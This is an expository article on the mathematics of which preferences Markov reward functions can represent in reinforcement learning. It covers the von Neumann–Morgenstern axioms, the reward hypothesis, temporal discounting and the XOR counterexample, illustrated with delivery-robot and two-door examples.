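# What Markov reward functions can and cannot represent

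## What it means for a reward to represent a preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The designer writes a rule for assigning reward instead of describing the right behaviour step by step, so the rule has to capture everything the designer cares about. Whether a rule can always do this is a mathematical question. Part of that question is when numbers can represent a person's preferences, which economists and mathematicians were working out long before anyone built a learning machine.

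### A delivery robot

In this example, a robot has to take one parcel from a depot to a customer. It can be in three states: at the depot, at the customer's door with the parcel delivered, or in the canal. At the depot it has three actions: take the road, take the towpath beside the canal, or wait. The road gets it to the customer with probability 0.8; otherwise a roadblock leaves it at the depot. The towpath gets it to the customer or puts it in the canal, each with probability 0.5. The run ends when the robot delivers the parcel or lands in the canal.

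These states, actions and probabilities, together with a reward and a discount factor (explained below), form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robot that has already met four roadblocks has the same 0.8 chance on the road as one that has met none. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, points out that this assumption restricts nothing in principle, because one can always enlarge the state to include the past.

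A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state. "Always take the road", "always take the towpath" and "always wait" are deterministic policies. "Toss a coin to choose between the road and waiting" is a stochastic one. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 10 for reaching the customer, −50 for landing in the canal and 0 for anything else. This reward is scalar because it is a single real number rather than separate scores for punctuality and safety. It is also Markov because it depends only on the latest step. A rule that halved the reward after a third roadblock would not be Markov here, because the state "at the depot" doesn't include a count of roadblocks.

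The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, delivery at the first attempt has a return of 10, at the second 9, and at the third 8.1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, and it favours finishing early. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ more literally, as the chance that the whole interaction stops after any given step.

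A policy's score is its expected return, the average of its possible returns weighted by their probabilities. For "always take the road", the expected return V solves V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because a roadblock puts the robot back where it started, one step later. That gives about 9.76. The expected return is 0 for "always wait" and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20 for "always take the towpath". This order should suit a designer who would rather leave the parcel undelivered than take a 50% chance of losing the robot.

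*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a few reasons to use Markov rewards, even though rewards that depend on the whole history could express more. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and they match the everyday idea of what a state of affairs is worth right now. Rewards over histories are also hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

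### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning's working assumption, the reward hypothesis, is that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as an attempt to maximize the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) credits this 2004 formulation to Richard Sutton and cites later versions by Michael Littman in 2017 and in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The paper makes "well thought of" precise by requiring that, for any preference, there is a reward and a discount that rank policies in the same order as the preference does.

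Sutton offered this as a hypothesis, but *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers now presuppose it in their work and seldom debate it.

A more ambitious thesis followed in 2021, with Sutton among its four authors. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can all be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Their example is a squirrel. An animal that does nothing but minimize hunger still needs to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead the squirrels that might steal them. The two theses are easy to run together, and a footnote in the paper warns against it: the reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can represent, while "reward is enough" concerns which abilities emerge from pursuing any one of them. The thesis could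 be right about squirrels even if some goals had no reward at all. (The reward in question is scalar, and Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to exactly that.)

The paper concedes in passing that "in principle, any behaviour can be encoded" by a reward chosen to induce it. Abel and colleagues start from a similar statement, that for any desired behaviour or task "there must exist a reward signal" that gets an agent to learn it, and then test it. Applied to values, the claim becomes that reinforcement learning with the right reward can instill any value, such as honesty, caution, or a rule that nobody may break for any gain.

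That claim is true only if a reward that represents the value exists and training on that reward produces an agent that acts on the value. The available theorems address the first condition, and they start from a definition of preference.

### Preferences between gambles

When chance affects what happens, a policy determines a probability distribution over trajectories. The policy "always take the road", for example, delivers on the first attempt with probability 0.8, on the second with 0.16, on the third with 0.032, and so on. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on MDPs with ranked objectives, applies the term to reinforcement learning. A preference between two policies is therefore a preference between two lotteries over trajectories.

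Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, trace the theory of such preferences from Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 through Frank Ramsey in the 1920s to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose version from the 1940s is used in reinforcement learning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had games in mind, and in many games only the final position matters. In reinforcement learning, the outcome has to be the whole trajectory, because a robot may scrape a wall on the way to a perfect delivery, or keep working without ever reaching a final position.

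A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means that they are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms are four conditions on a preference.

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone who would be equally content with an apple or a banana satisfies this. Someone who looks at two job offers in two different countries and has no verdict, not even that they are equally good, does not.
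- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A diner who prefers Thai food to pizza and pizza to sushi has to prefer Thai food to sushi.
- *Independence*: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two equally weighted coins. One pays an apple on heads, the other a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. Whoever prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin, whatever the weighting, because the coins differ only on heads.
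- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Take a commuter who likes a seat on the train better than standing, and standing better than missing the train. Some gamble between a seat and a missed train must be exactly as good to her as standing for certain.

The vNM theorem states that a preference over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign each lottery A a number u(A), its utility, so that two conditions hold: A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

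The direction of the theorem that matters most here is from the utility function to the axioms. Expected return is a probability-weighted average, so anyone who has an agent maximize it accepts all four axioms. The robot's designer may never have considered how much risk of the canal is acceptable for a prompt delivery, but the rewards of 10 and −50 determine the answer. Delivery at the third attempt has a return of 8.1. Solving 10p − 50(1 − p) = 8.1 gives p ≈ 0.968, so under this reward a sure third-attempt delivery is exactly as good as a gamble with a 96.8% chance of immediate delivery and a 3.2% chance of the canal. A designer who finds that tradeoff absurd can change the −50, but any finite number implies some tradeoff. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan therefore recommend asking whether the goal obeys the axioms before writing a reward.

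The utility function u is not quite unique. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant leaves every comparison unchanged, just as temperatures keep their order when converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, say that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare rewards to the words of a language, with the number as notation and the preference ordering it refers to as its meaning. Two reward functions with quite different numbers therefore mean the same thing if they yield the same ordering.

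Adding a constant to the utility of every trajectory leaves preferences unchanged, but adding a constant to the reward of every step can change them when runs can differ in length. If the delivery robot gets an extra 2 for each step before the run ends, the value of "always take the road" rises to about 12.2 and the value of "always wait" rises to 20. The best policy is then to wait in the depot forever, collecting the bonus.

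*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the theorem to trajectories, which yields a function that assigns a number to each whole trajectory. Such a function can assign any utility to "delivery after exactly three roadblocks". A Markov reward function has to build that utility from the rewards at individual steps, each fixed without regard to what came before. It can therefore represent a preference only if the preference satisfies a further axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

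### Three standards of success

Authors mean different things when they ask whether a reward "captures" a task, and the answer depends a good deal on which meaning they choose.

The most lenient standard is that the desired policy should be optimal. A reward function can always meet this standard for a deterministic policy without memory, which gives a single fixed action in each state. The reward is 0 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes this construction in an appendix. It works because no reward is ever above 0, so no return is either. The desired policy gets a return of exactly 0, and any policy that has some chance of departing from it gets less. The construction works whatever the policy does, whether it makes a robot act politely, vandalize property or drive in circles.

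By this standard, a reward does exist for any behaviour within the limits of the recipe. Skalse and Abate note that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since if all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too. Similarly, "wait once, then take the road" requires memory because it calls for two different actions in the same state. Under any Markov reward that makes this plan optimal, "always take the road" does at least as well.

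The recipe is also of little use, because a designer who can write the reward must already know the right action in every state and could program the robot to take it. Bowling and colleagues raise a related worry about defining goals through behaviour: it leaves an intelligent agent little to do except carry out someone else's policy.

A stricter standard requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. The reward represents the designer's preference if J(π₁) < J(π₂) exactly when the designer prefers π₂ to π₁. Skalse and Abate apply this standard to all policies, including stochastic ones, while Abel and colleagues apply it only to deterministic policies and allow the designer to leave some pairs unranked. The table shows how much the ranking standard differs from the lenient one for the delivery robot. It gives the expected return of the robot's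 three deterministic policies under three rewards, all with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | 10 for delivery, −50 for the canal | 10 for delivery, −5 for the canal | Recipe: 0 for taking the road, −1 for any other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the road | 9.76 | 9.76 | 0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Always take the towpath | −20 | 2.5 | −1 |

All three rewards make the road optimal. But under the recipe, the towpath ranks far above waiting, because the robot on the towpath receives one penalty and then the run ends, whether or not it has fallen in the water, while the waiting robot is penalized at every step. For a designer who worries about the robot's safety, this reward identifies the best policy but ranks the other two in the wrong order.

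The full ranking hardly matters when there are only three policies and the agent will end up on the road anyway. But a robot with 100 states and 10 actions in each has 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and real robots have far more states than that. Skalse and Abate argue for the full ranking because training in a complex environment typically can't find the best policy. The designer gets an imperfect policy instead, and which one depends on how the reward orders the imperfect policies. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote a passage in which Sutton and Barto explain that maximizing reward means always trying to increase it and need not mean ever reaching the maximum.

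Abel and colleagues make the same argument with a small grid that has a goal square and a fire square. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish between an agent that walks into the fire and one that stands still at the start, although most people would want it to.

The strictest standard requires the reward to correctly rank trajectories, or lotteries over trajectories, instead of policies. Ranking trajectories that are certain to occur is not enough to guide a choice under risk. The two rewards with −50 and −5 for the canal rank individual runs identically: sooner deliveries above later ones, any delivery above waiting forever, and the canal at the bottom. But they rank the towpath and waiting differently, because that ranking depends on how bad the canal is, not just on its being the worst outcome. Preferences over lotteries capture this information, which is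 why the vNM axioms are about lotteries.

A correct ranking of policies also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of trajectories. If the customer doesn't care when the parcel comes, the reward with −50 still ranks the robot's three deterministic policies correctly, but it assigns 10 to a first-attempt delivery and 8.1 to a third-attempt delivery, even though the customer values them equally.

A reward that ranks policies correctly in one city may fail in another. The lottery standard avoids this problem because Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over distributions of histories, without reference to the world in which the agent will act. A reward that ranks all of those distributions correctly also ranks policies correctly in any city, with any pattern of roadblocks, at least over a fixed number of steps. For runs that never end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at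 least as good as another if it is at least as good at every horizon from some point on.

How much an impossibility proof matters therefore depends on the standard it uses. If no Markov reward makes the desired behaviour optimal, even perfect training on a Markov reward can't be relied on to produce it. The claim that reinforcement learning can instill any value is then seriously doubtful for that case, unless someone changes the state or the kind of reward. If the failure concerns only the full ranking, it might be confined to pairs of policies so bad that no sensible training run would end near either, or it might involve the mediocre policies where training usually stops. The proof alone doesn't show which. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer would lose, in the worst case, by using the closest Markov reward to a preference that no Markov reward matches exactly.

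## When a Markov reward exists

A designer whose preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms already has a reward of a kind. The vNM theorem supplies a utility u(h) for every history h, and the designer can pay that utility out in instalments. Write h·t for the history h followed by one more step t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility that it brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

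When the rewards are added up over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole run minus the utility of the empty history, which can be set to zero. For example, a designer might want two parcels delivered and not care about a third, with utilities of 0, 1, 1.9 and 1.9 for no, one, two and three deliveries. The successive rewards are then 1, 0.9 and 0. The same method works for every preference that obeys the vNM axioms, so on this reading the reward hypothesis is trivially true of all of them.

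It is also of little use, because the reward for a delivery depends on everything that happened earlier. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing it requires remembering the whole run, which a bounded agent, or a bounded observer giving the rewards, may be unable to do. With only two actions, there are 2,046 possible histories of one to ten steps, and the recipe gives each its own number.

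### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward has to assign a step the same number wherever in the run it occurs. The extra condition that makes this possible is called temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be lotteries over histories, and let t·A be the lottery in which step t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B.

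An axiom about preferences can't mention "difference in value" directly, since values are what the theorem is supposed to deliver. Gambles get around this. Start from the intended equation, u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + γ(t), and each side becomes the expected utility of a lottery. The axiom states that the designer is indifferent between those two lotteries:

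1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot has a good day or a bad one, and a pause must come before one of the two. If γ(t) = 1, the designer doesn't mind which day the pause comes before. If γ(t) is below 1, a pause before the good day is worse than a pause before the bad day, and the axiom fixes by how much. If γ(t) = 0, nothing after the step matters. The designer might take this view, for example, once the robot is in the canal.

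### The theorem and its proof

The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that a preference over lotteries of finite histories satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u = 0 for the empty history,

and the expected value of u ranks all lotteries as the preference does. Unrolled over three steps, u is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is a return in the familiar sense, except that each step brings its own discount.

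The vNM theorem provides a utility function u, which we shift so that the empty history has utility 0. We define the reward r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. We then apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B = the empty history. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t)·0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the equation above.

Conversely, if the equation holds, expected utility guarantees the first four axioms. For the fifth, u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). Setting them equal, rearranging and dividing by 1 + γ(t) shows that the axiom's two lotteries have the same expected utility.

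The proof is short because the fifth axiom is nearly the conclusion restated in terms of preferences alone. This lets one test the conclusion by asking a designer questions about gambles, before anyone has written a reward. The theorem also shows that the rewards are unique up to a positive factor. No constant can be added to them, because the empty history fixes the zero point. This is why the bonus of 2 per step made the delivery robot wait forever.

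### What a third delivery must be worth

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel (d) or wait (w) at each step. The designer sets u(d) = 1 to fix the scale and u(w) = 0 because they consider waiting worth nothing. The designer's answers to two more questions determine everything else.

The designer is indifferent between "wait, then deliver" and a gamble that gives a delivery with probability 0.9 and a wait otherwise. The gamble has utility 0.9. By the theorem, u(wd) = r(w) + γ(w)u(d) = γ(w), so γ(w) = 0.9.

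The designer is also indifferent between one certain delivery and a gamble that gives two deliveries with probability 1/1.9 (about 53%) and a wait otherwise. The certain delivery is worth 1, so u(dd) = 1.9. By the theorem, u(dd) = 1 + γ(d), so γ(d) = 0.9 too.

The theorem implies that u(ddd) = 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, even though nobody has asked about three deliveries. The third delivery adds 0.81 and a fourth would add 0.729. Each further delivery would add less, but the amount would never reach zero.

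The designer from the beginning, who finds a third delivery worthless, has u(ddd) = 1.9 and therefore breaks the axiom. With t = d, A = dd and B = d, the axiom requires indifference between two deliveries for certain and a lottery with a 53% chance of three deliveries and a 47% chance of one. This designer prefers the certain two, worth 1.9, to the lottery, worth about 1.47, because a third delivery adds nothing to offset the risk of getting only one. So no Markov reward over the steps d and w represents the preference.

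Different numbers would not help, because under any reward of the required form, the third delivery adds γ(d) times as much value as the second. If the second adds value, γ(d) is above zero, so the third adds value too.

A household that ordered two parcels can rationally have no use for a third. Its preference lacks a Markov reward because the description of the steps treats every delivery as the same event. If the state includes a counter, the first, second and later deliveries become different steps, and rewards of 1, 1 and 0 with a discount of 0.9 give exactly 1, 1.9 and 1.9 for one, two and three deliveries. Whether a Markov reward exists therefore depends on what the state records. If it records the whole history, every preference that obeys the vNM axioms has a Markov reward, but that reward is again the trivial one.

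People's impatience can also produce a violation. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, when the hundredth day comes, would rather take the $100 than wait. If the same person would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, then adding a hundred days of waiting before both options reverses the preference. The wait can't do this if it only multiplies the difference in value between the options by a factor that is never negative, because that can shrink or erase the difference but can't change its sign. Bowling and colleagues note that they don't specifically address hyperbolic discounting, which is often used to model this kind of impatience.

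### What the theorem takes for granted

Sutton's sentence is informal, so a theorem about it needs an interpretation of each phrase. Bowling and colleagues list their interpretations as numbered assumptions, separate from the axioms.

Because goals here are preferences over finite histories, policies are compared only through the histories they produce. Suppose a designer wants a robot that would brake if a child ran out, but the robot works in a warehouse where no child ever does. Two policies that differ only in whether the robot would brake for a child produce identical histories in that warehouse, so the designer has to count them as equally good there. The designer can still express the wish when ranking histories in which a child appears.

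They take "cumulative sum" to allow a discount that varies from step to step, a generalization they credit to Martha White. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return. A γ of 1 everywhere gives an undiscounted total, which also covers average reward, because a policy with a higher average reward eventually has the larger total. A γ of 0 at the end of each episode separates the episodes. The preference determines γ(t), so the designer doesn't pick among these objectives.

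The first version of the theorem concerns an agent that has its own goals and can compute the reward from what it observes. Usually, though, a designer has the goal and the agent only receives a signal. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by stating the axioms for the designer's observations, which may include more than the agent sees. The designer then multiplies each reward by all the earlier discounts before passing it to the agent. In the delivery example, the agent would receive 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 for the same action. The reward is Markov in the designer's records, but the number the agent receives also depends on how far the run has gone. Bowling and colleagues also mention that the designer could instead give the agent the reward and the discount as two separate inputs.

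### Why the discount has to vary

Fewer preferences could be represented by a Markov reward if the discount had to be the same at every step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a walker on a cliff that has three parallel paths. The walker can jump down to the next path but never climb back up. Staying forever on the low path has utility 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. These preferences don't seem irrational. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps and shows that no fixed γ below 1 fits all of these utilities.

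The following numbers reproduce the problem. Suppose the best route is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle path, and taking one extra step on the starting path first lowers each value by 10. With a fixed γ, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ, because that step followed by the best route is worth 60. Staying on the high path forever is then worth (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, staying on the middle path forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). The middle path's value is 10 higher for every γ, although the walker considers the high path better by 50. At γ = 0.9, the high path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, as Pitis reports.

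Separate discounts remove the conflict. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, staying forever is worth 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and taking one step before the best route is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, both as required. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 also give the required values.

Pitis derives the general form from seven axioms on "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy. Four are a version of the vNM axioms. The other three require that policies generating the same process be valued equally, that plans made before an action agree with preferences after it, and that the far future eventually stop mattering. The result is again a reward plus a discounted future, except that the "discount" on an individual step may exceed 1 as long as there is discounting in the long run. An example would be an investment that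 raises the stakes of everything after it. Bowling and colleagues exclude such steps by capping γ(t) at 1.

Earlier authors defended such a cap by arguing that repeating a step with a factor above 1 forever would make utilities grow without bound. Pitis replies that this matters only if the repetition can happen. A chess player, for example, need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever, because no such game is possible.

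A fixed discount is enough for someone who cares only about the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function keeps the optimal policy optimal and gives the right value to that policy and to every one-action departure from it. This reward is the optimal utility of the current action minus γ times the expected optimal utility of the next state. The rewards for the cliff came from this formula, so the walker's best route stays best while the two inferior routes swap ranks. This is again the gap between making one policy optimal and ranking all policies, which Pitis, too, calls potentially serious.

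The distinction also affects what an impossibility proof shows. Skalse and Abate, unlike Pitis or Bowling and colleagues, hold the discount fixed, so their proofs leave open whether a Markov reward could represent the preference if the discount varied by step.

### Weaker and stronger conditions

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* reaches a similar formula from an axiom that is easier to judge intuitively. The axiom, memorylessness, requires that the past never change how two futures compare. Formally, for any past τ and any two lotteries L and M over what comes next, τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M. The designer who wants two parcels violates this axiom, because she prefers a delivery to no delivery at the start of the day but is indifferent between them after two deliveries.

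The proof derives a multiplier on future utility from memorylessness, which does not itself assume one. If a step t leaves all comparisons between later lotteries unchanged, then u(t·L) and u(L) are two utility functions for the same preference. By the vNM theorem, they can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L), where r(t) is the reward and m(t) applies to everything that follows. A designer thus needs two numbers per step instead of one per trajectory.

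Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the vNM axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. When γ(t) = 0, nothing after that step matters, so all futures tie, including those that did not tie before. Strict memorylessness forbids this, so *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds a clause allowing terminal events to make the designer indifferent among all continuations.

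*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* needs a stronger condition, called additivity, to get the plain sum of rewards with no multiplier. Suppose two gambles each contain, with the same probability p, a branch beginning with the past τ₁. Additivity requires that replacing τ₁ with another past τ₂ in both branches leaves the comparison of the gambles unchanged, even if the rest of the two gambles differs. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to interpret directly and suggests considering a consequence instead, which is that one can ignore the parts of a run that are already settled and optimize each open part separately. The designer with γ = 0.9 violates additivity, since under a plain sum two deliveries would be worth 2, not 1.9.

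| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h |
|---|---|
| None | Any function of the whole history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ for all steps | r(t) + γu(h) |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |

The last row is less restrictive than it looks, because a designer can replace a constant discount with a chance of ending the run after each step.

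*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* presents memorylessness as a natural partner to the Markov assumption, since a state that holds everything needed to predict the future should also hold everything needed to compare futures. The household with two parcels shows the weakness in this argument. The number of parcels already delivered may not affect traffic or roadblocks, so a state built for prediction would leave it out, yet it determines how much another delivery is worth. Pitis offers a more practical defence. Typical learning agents choose based on the current state alone, so memorylessness can be treated as a constraint on how to build the agent instead of a truth about rational preference.

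### In what sense the hypothesis is settled

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues set out to specify completely the requirements on goals under which the hypothesis holds, rather than give "a simple affirmation or refutation". Someone who wants to dispute the hypothesis now has to name a goal that violates an axiom or an assumption and argue that the goal is still sensible. The many candidates include "Always move in the same direction", which violates the fifth axiom; limits on average cost, which can violate independence and continuity; and a priority that nothing can outweigh, which violates continuity.

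Later authors have largely accepted the theorem on these terms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled" and uses the five axioms to describe open-ended evolution, a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was not meant to cover.

David Abel, a co-author of the theorem, is more tentative about its framework. Abel and Ho describe the rule for comparing policies by their eventual histories as natural but "just one choice", and they list the right axioms for goals as an open question. Abel's papers also differ on what counts as a Markov reward. Abel and Ho's table of ways to specify a goal puts average reward among those that express more than Markov reward, whereas the 2023 paper includes average reward in its definition of the hypothesis.

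None of the work from 2025 and 2026 overturns the theorem, but several papers change one of its assumptions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* drops continuity and proves counterparts of the results on memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference in which the reward is a list of numbers. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) applies the axioms to preferences between distributions of returns. It shows that, for a preference that obeys the vNM axioms, the fifth axiom holds exactly when the utility function has the property the paper calls indifference to γ.

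*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment, and not to the agent's own choices, where having options may be worth something in itself. Many reinforcement learning methods have the agent choose at random, with better actions more likely, and add a bonus to its score for keeping the choice spread out. With two actions worth 10 each and a standard setting of the bonus, the choice between them is worth 10 + ln 2, about 10.69. Independence would rule out this bonus if it applied to the agent's choices, because a coin toss between two things worth 10 is worth 10. With the restriction, the reward and the step-dependent discount remain. The exact size of the bonus follows from a new axiom, which ties how often the agent picks an action to how much it would lose if that action were unavailable. Pitis concedes that this axiom is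 a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how little of the past the state must record when preferences depend on history. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Haskell merges two histories when they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and both conditions still hold after any shared next step. Haskell proves that no coarser memory supports a step-by-step evaluation of the same preferences. This evaluation may combine present and future in more general ways than adding a reward to a discounted utility, so the result doesn't guarantee that a Markov reward exists.

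Adding memory to the state can fix only failures of the fifth axiom. The history-dependent reward r(t; h) presupposes a utility function, and a preference that breaks one of the vNM axioms has no such function, however much the state records. Even when memory works, it can greatly enlarge the state space. The household's designer needs only a counter that distinguishes none, one, and two or more deliveries. But Pitis, who proposed a similar merging of histories in 2019, noted that an environment with finitely many states may require uncountably many once the state has to record everything the preference depends on.

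## Always move in the same direction: tasks that tie choices together

The household in the last section wanted a delivery to be worth less after earlier deliveries. In other tasks, whether an action is good depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose a caretaker robot goes back and forth between the front and back doors of a house and, at each visit, leaves the door open or shut. The owner wants fresh air but no draught, so exactly one door should be open, and it doesn't matter which. The robot's state records only which door it is at. Opening the back door is right only if the robot keeps the front door shut.

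No Markov reward over these two states captures the owner's wish. The example is a household version of a counterexample from Abel and colleagues, who were the first to study systematically which tasks such rewards can express.

### Three ways to state a task

Their paper imagines a designer, Alice, with a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, that receives only rewards. What Alice wants is one question, and whether a reward can convey it to Bob is another. She can state her task in three forms:

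- *A set of acceptable policies.* Alice divides the deterministic policies into good and bad.
- *A partial order on policies.* Alice ranks some policies above others and may leave the rest unranked.
- *A partial order on trajectories.* Alice ranks runs of a fixed length. She might want the robot to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

A reward can capture a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a loose sense. Under the strict "equal" criterion, all acceptable policies must be optimal and all others worse. Under the looser "range" criterion, every acceptable policy must be better than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies may differ in value.

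The main theorem is that for each of the three forms there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. A single example proves all three cases.

### The proof

Let the robot start at the front door, with γ = 0.9. It is at the front door at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so rewards there carry a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26. Rewards at the back door carry a total weight of 0.9 + 0.9³ + … ≈ 4.74. The robot's choices don't affect these weights, because it walks to the other door whatever it does. The return of a policy is therefore a sum of one term per door:

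V(front action, back action) = 5.26 × r(front, front action) + 4.74 × r(back, back action)

Now add the returns of the two policies the owner wants. Each of the four possible terms appears exactly once. The same is true of the two policies the owner doesn't want, so

V(open, shut) + V(shut, open) = V(open, open) + V(shut, shut)

Suppose some reward makes both wanted policies optimal, with return M. Then both sides of the equation equal 2M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both equal M, and a robot that leaves both doors open is optimal too. The range criterion can't be met either, because if both wanted policies beat both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right.

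For example, a reward of 1 for opening the front door and 1 for shutting the back door gives 10 to one wanted policy and 0 to the other. The unwanted policies get values in between, 5.26 and 4.74.

This example is usually called XOR, short for "exclusive or", the logicians' term for "one or the other but not both". It also applies to the other two forms of task. A set of acceptable policies is a policy order with only two ranks. For two-step trajectories, the return is r(front, front action) + 0.9 × r(back, back action), and the same cancellation occurs.

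Abel and colleagues also prove that changing the discount or the rule for how actions move the robot between the two states does not make the task expressible. A discount that varies by step does not help either, because Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The owner prefers a shut back door after the front door is opened but an open one after the front door is shut, and the axiom rules out such reversals.

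Abel and Ho restate the theorem more strongly, saying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. Their version needs an exception for environments with a single state, where a reward can make any chosen set of actions optimal. With two states and two actions in each, XOR is such a set.

### Which sets of policies work

Skalse and Abate give the exact condition for the equal criterion. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it contains exactly the policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. A reward can make several actions optimal in a state, but whether an action is optimal there can't depend on what the agent does in another state.

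In the two-door example, the four deterministic policies form 15 non-empty sets, nine of which come from lists of allowed actions. The other six are "exactly one door open", "both doors in the same position", and the four sets that leave out a single policy. One of those four, "at least one door open", fails the equal criterion because, by the equation above, if three returns are equal, the fourth must be too. It passes the range criterion with a reward of 1 for opening either door, which gives returns of 10 for both open, 5.26 and 4.74 for one open, and 0 for none. The other three sets that leave out one policy also pass, so only two of the 15 sets fail the range criterion.

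Full rankings are harder to represent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) examines a small environment with four policies, which have 12 possible strict rankings if mirror images count as one. Rewards can represent six of them.

### Walking in a straight line

In the "always move in the same direction" task, a robot moves on a grid, and the state is its cell. The acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". The sum over states doesn't apply directly here, because the robot's direction affects which cells it visits. But a similar argument works if the robot may start in any cell. If all four policies are optimal, then all four directions are optimal actions in every cell. A policy that takes only optimal actions is itself optimal, so every policy is optimal, including one that goes left in one cell and up in the next.

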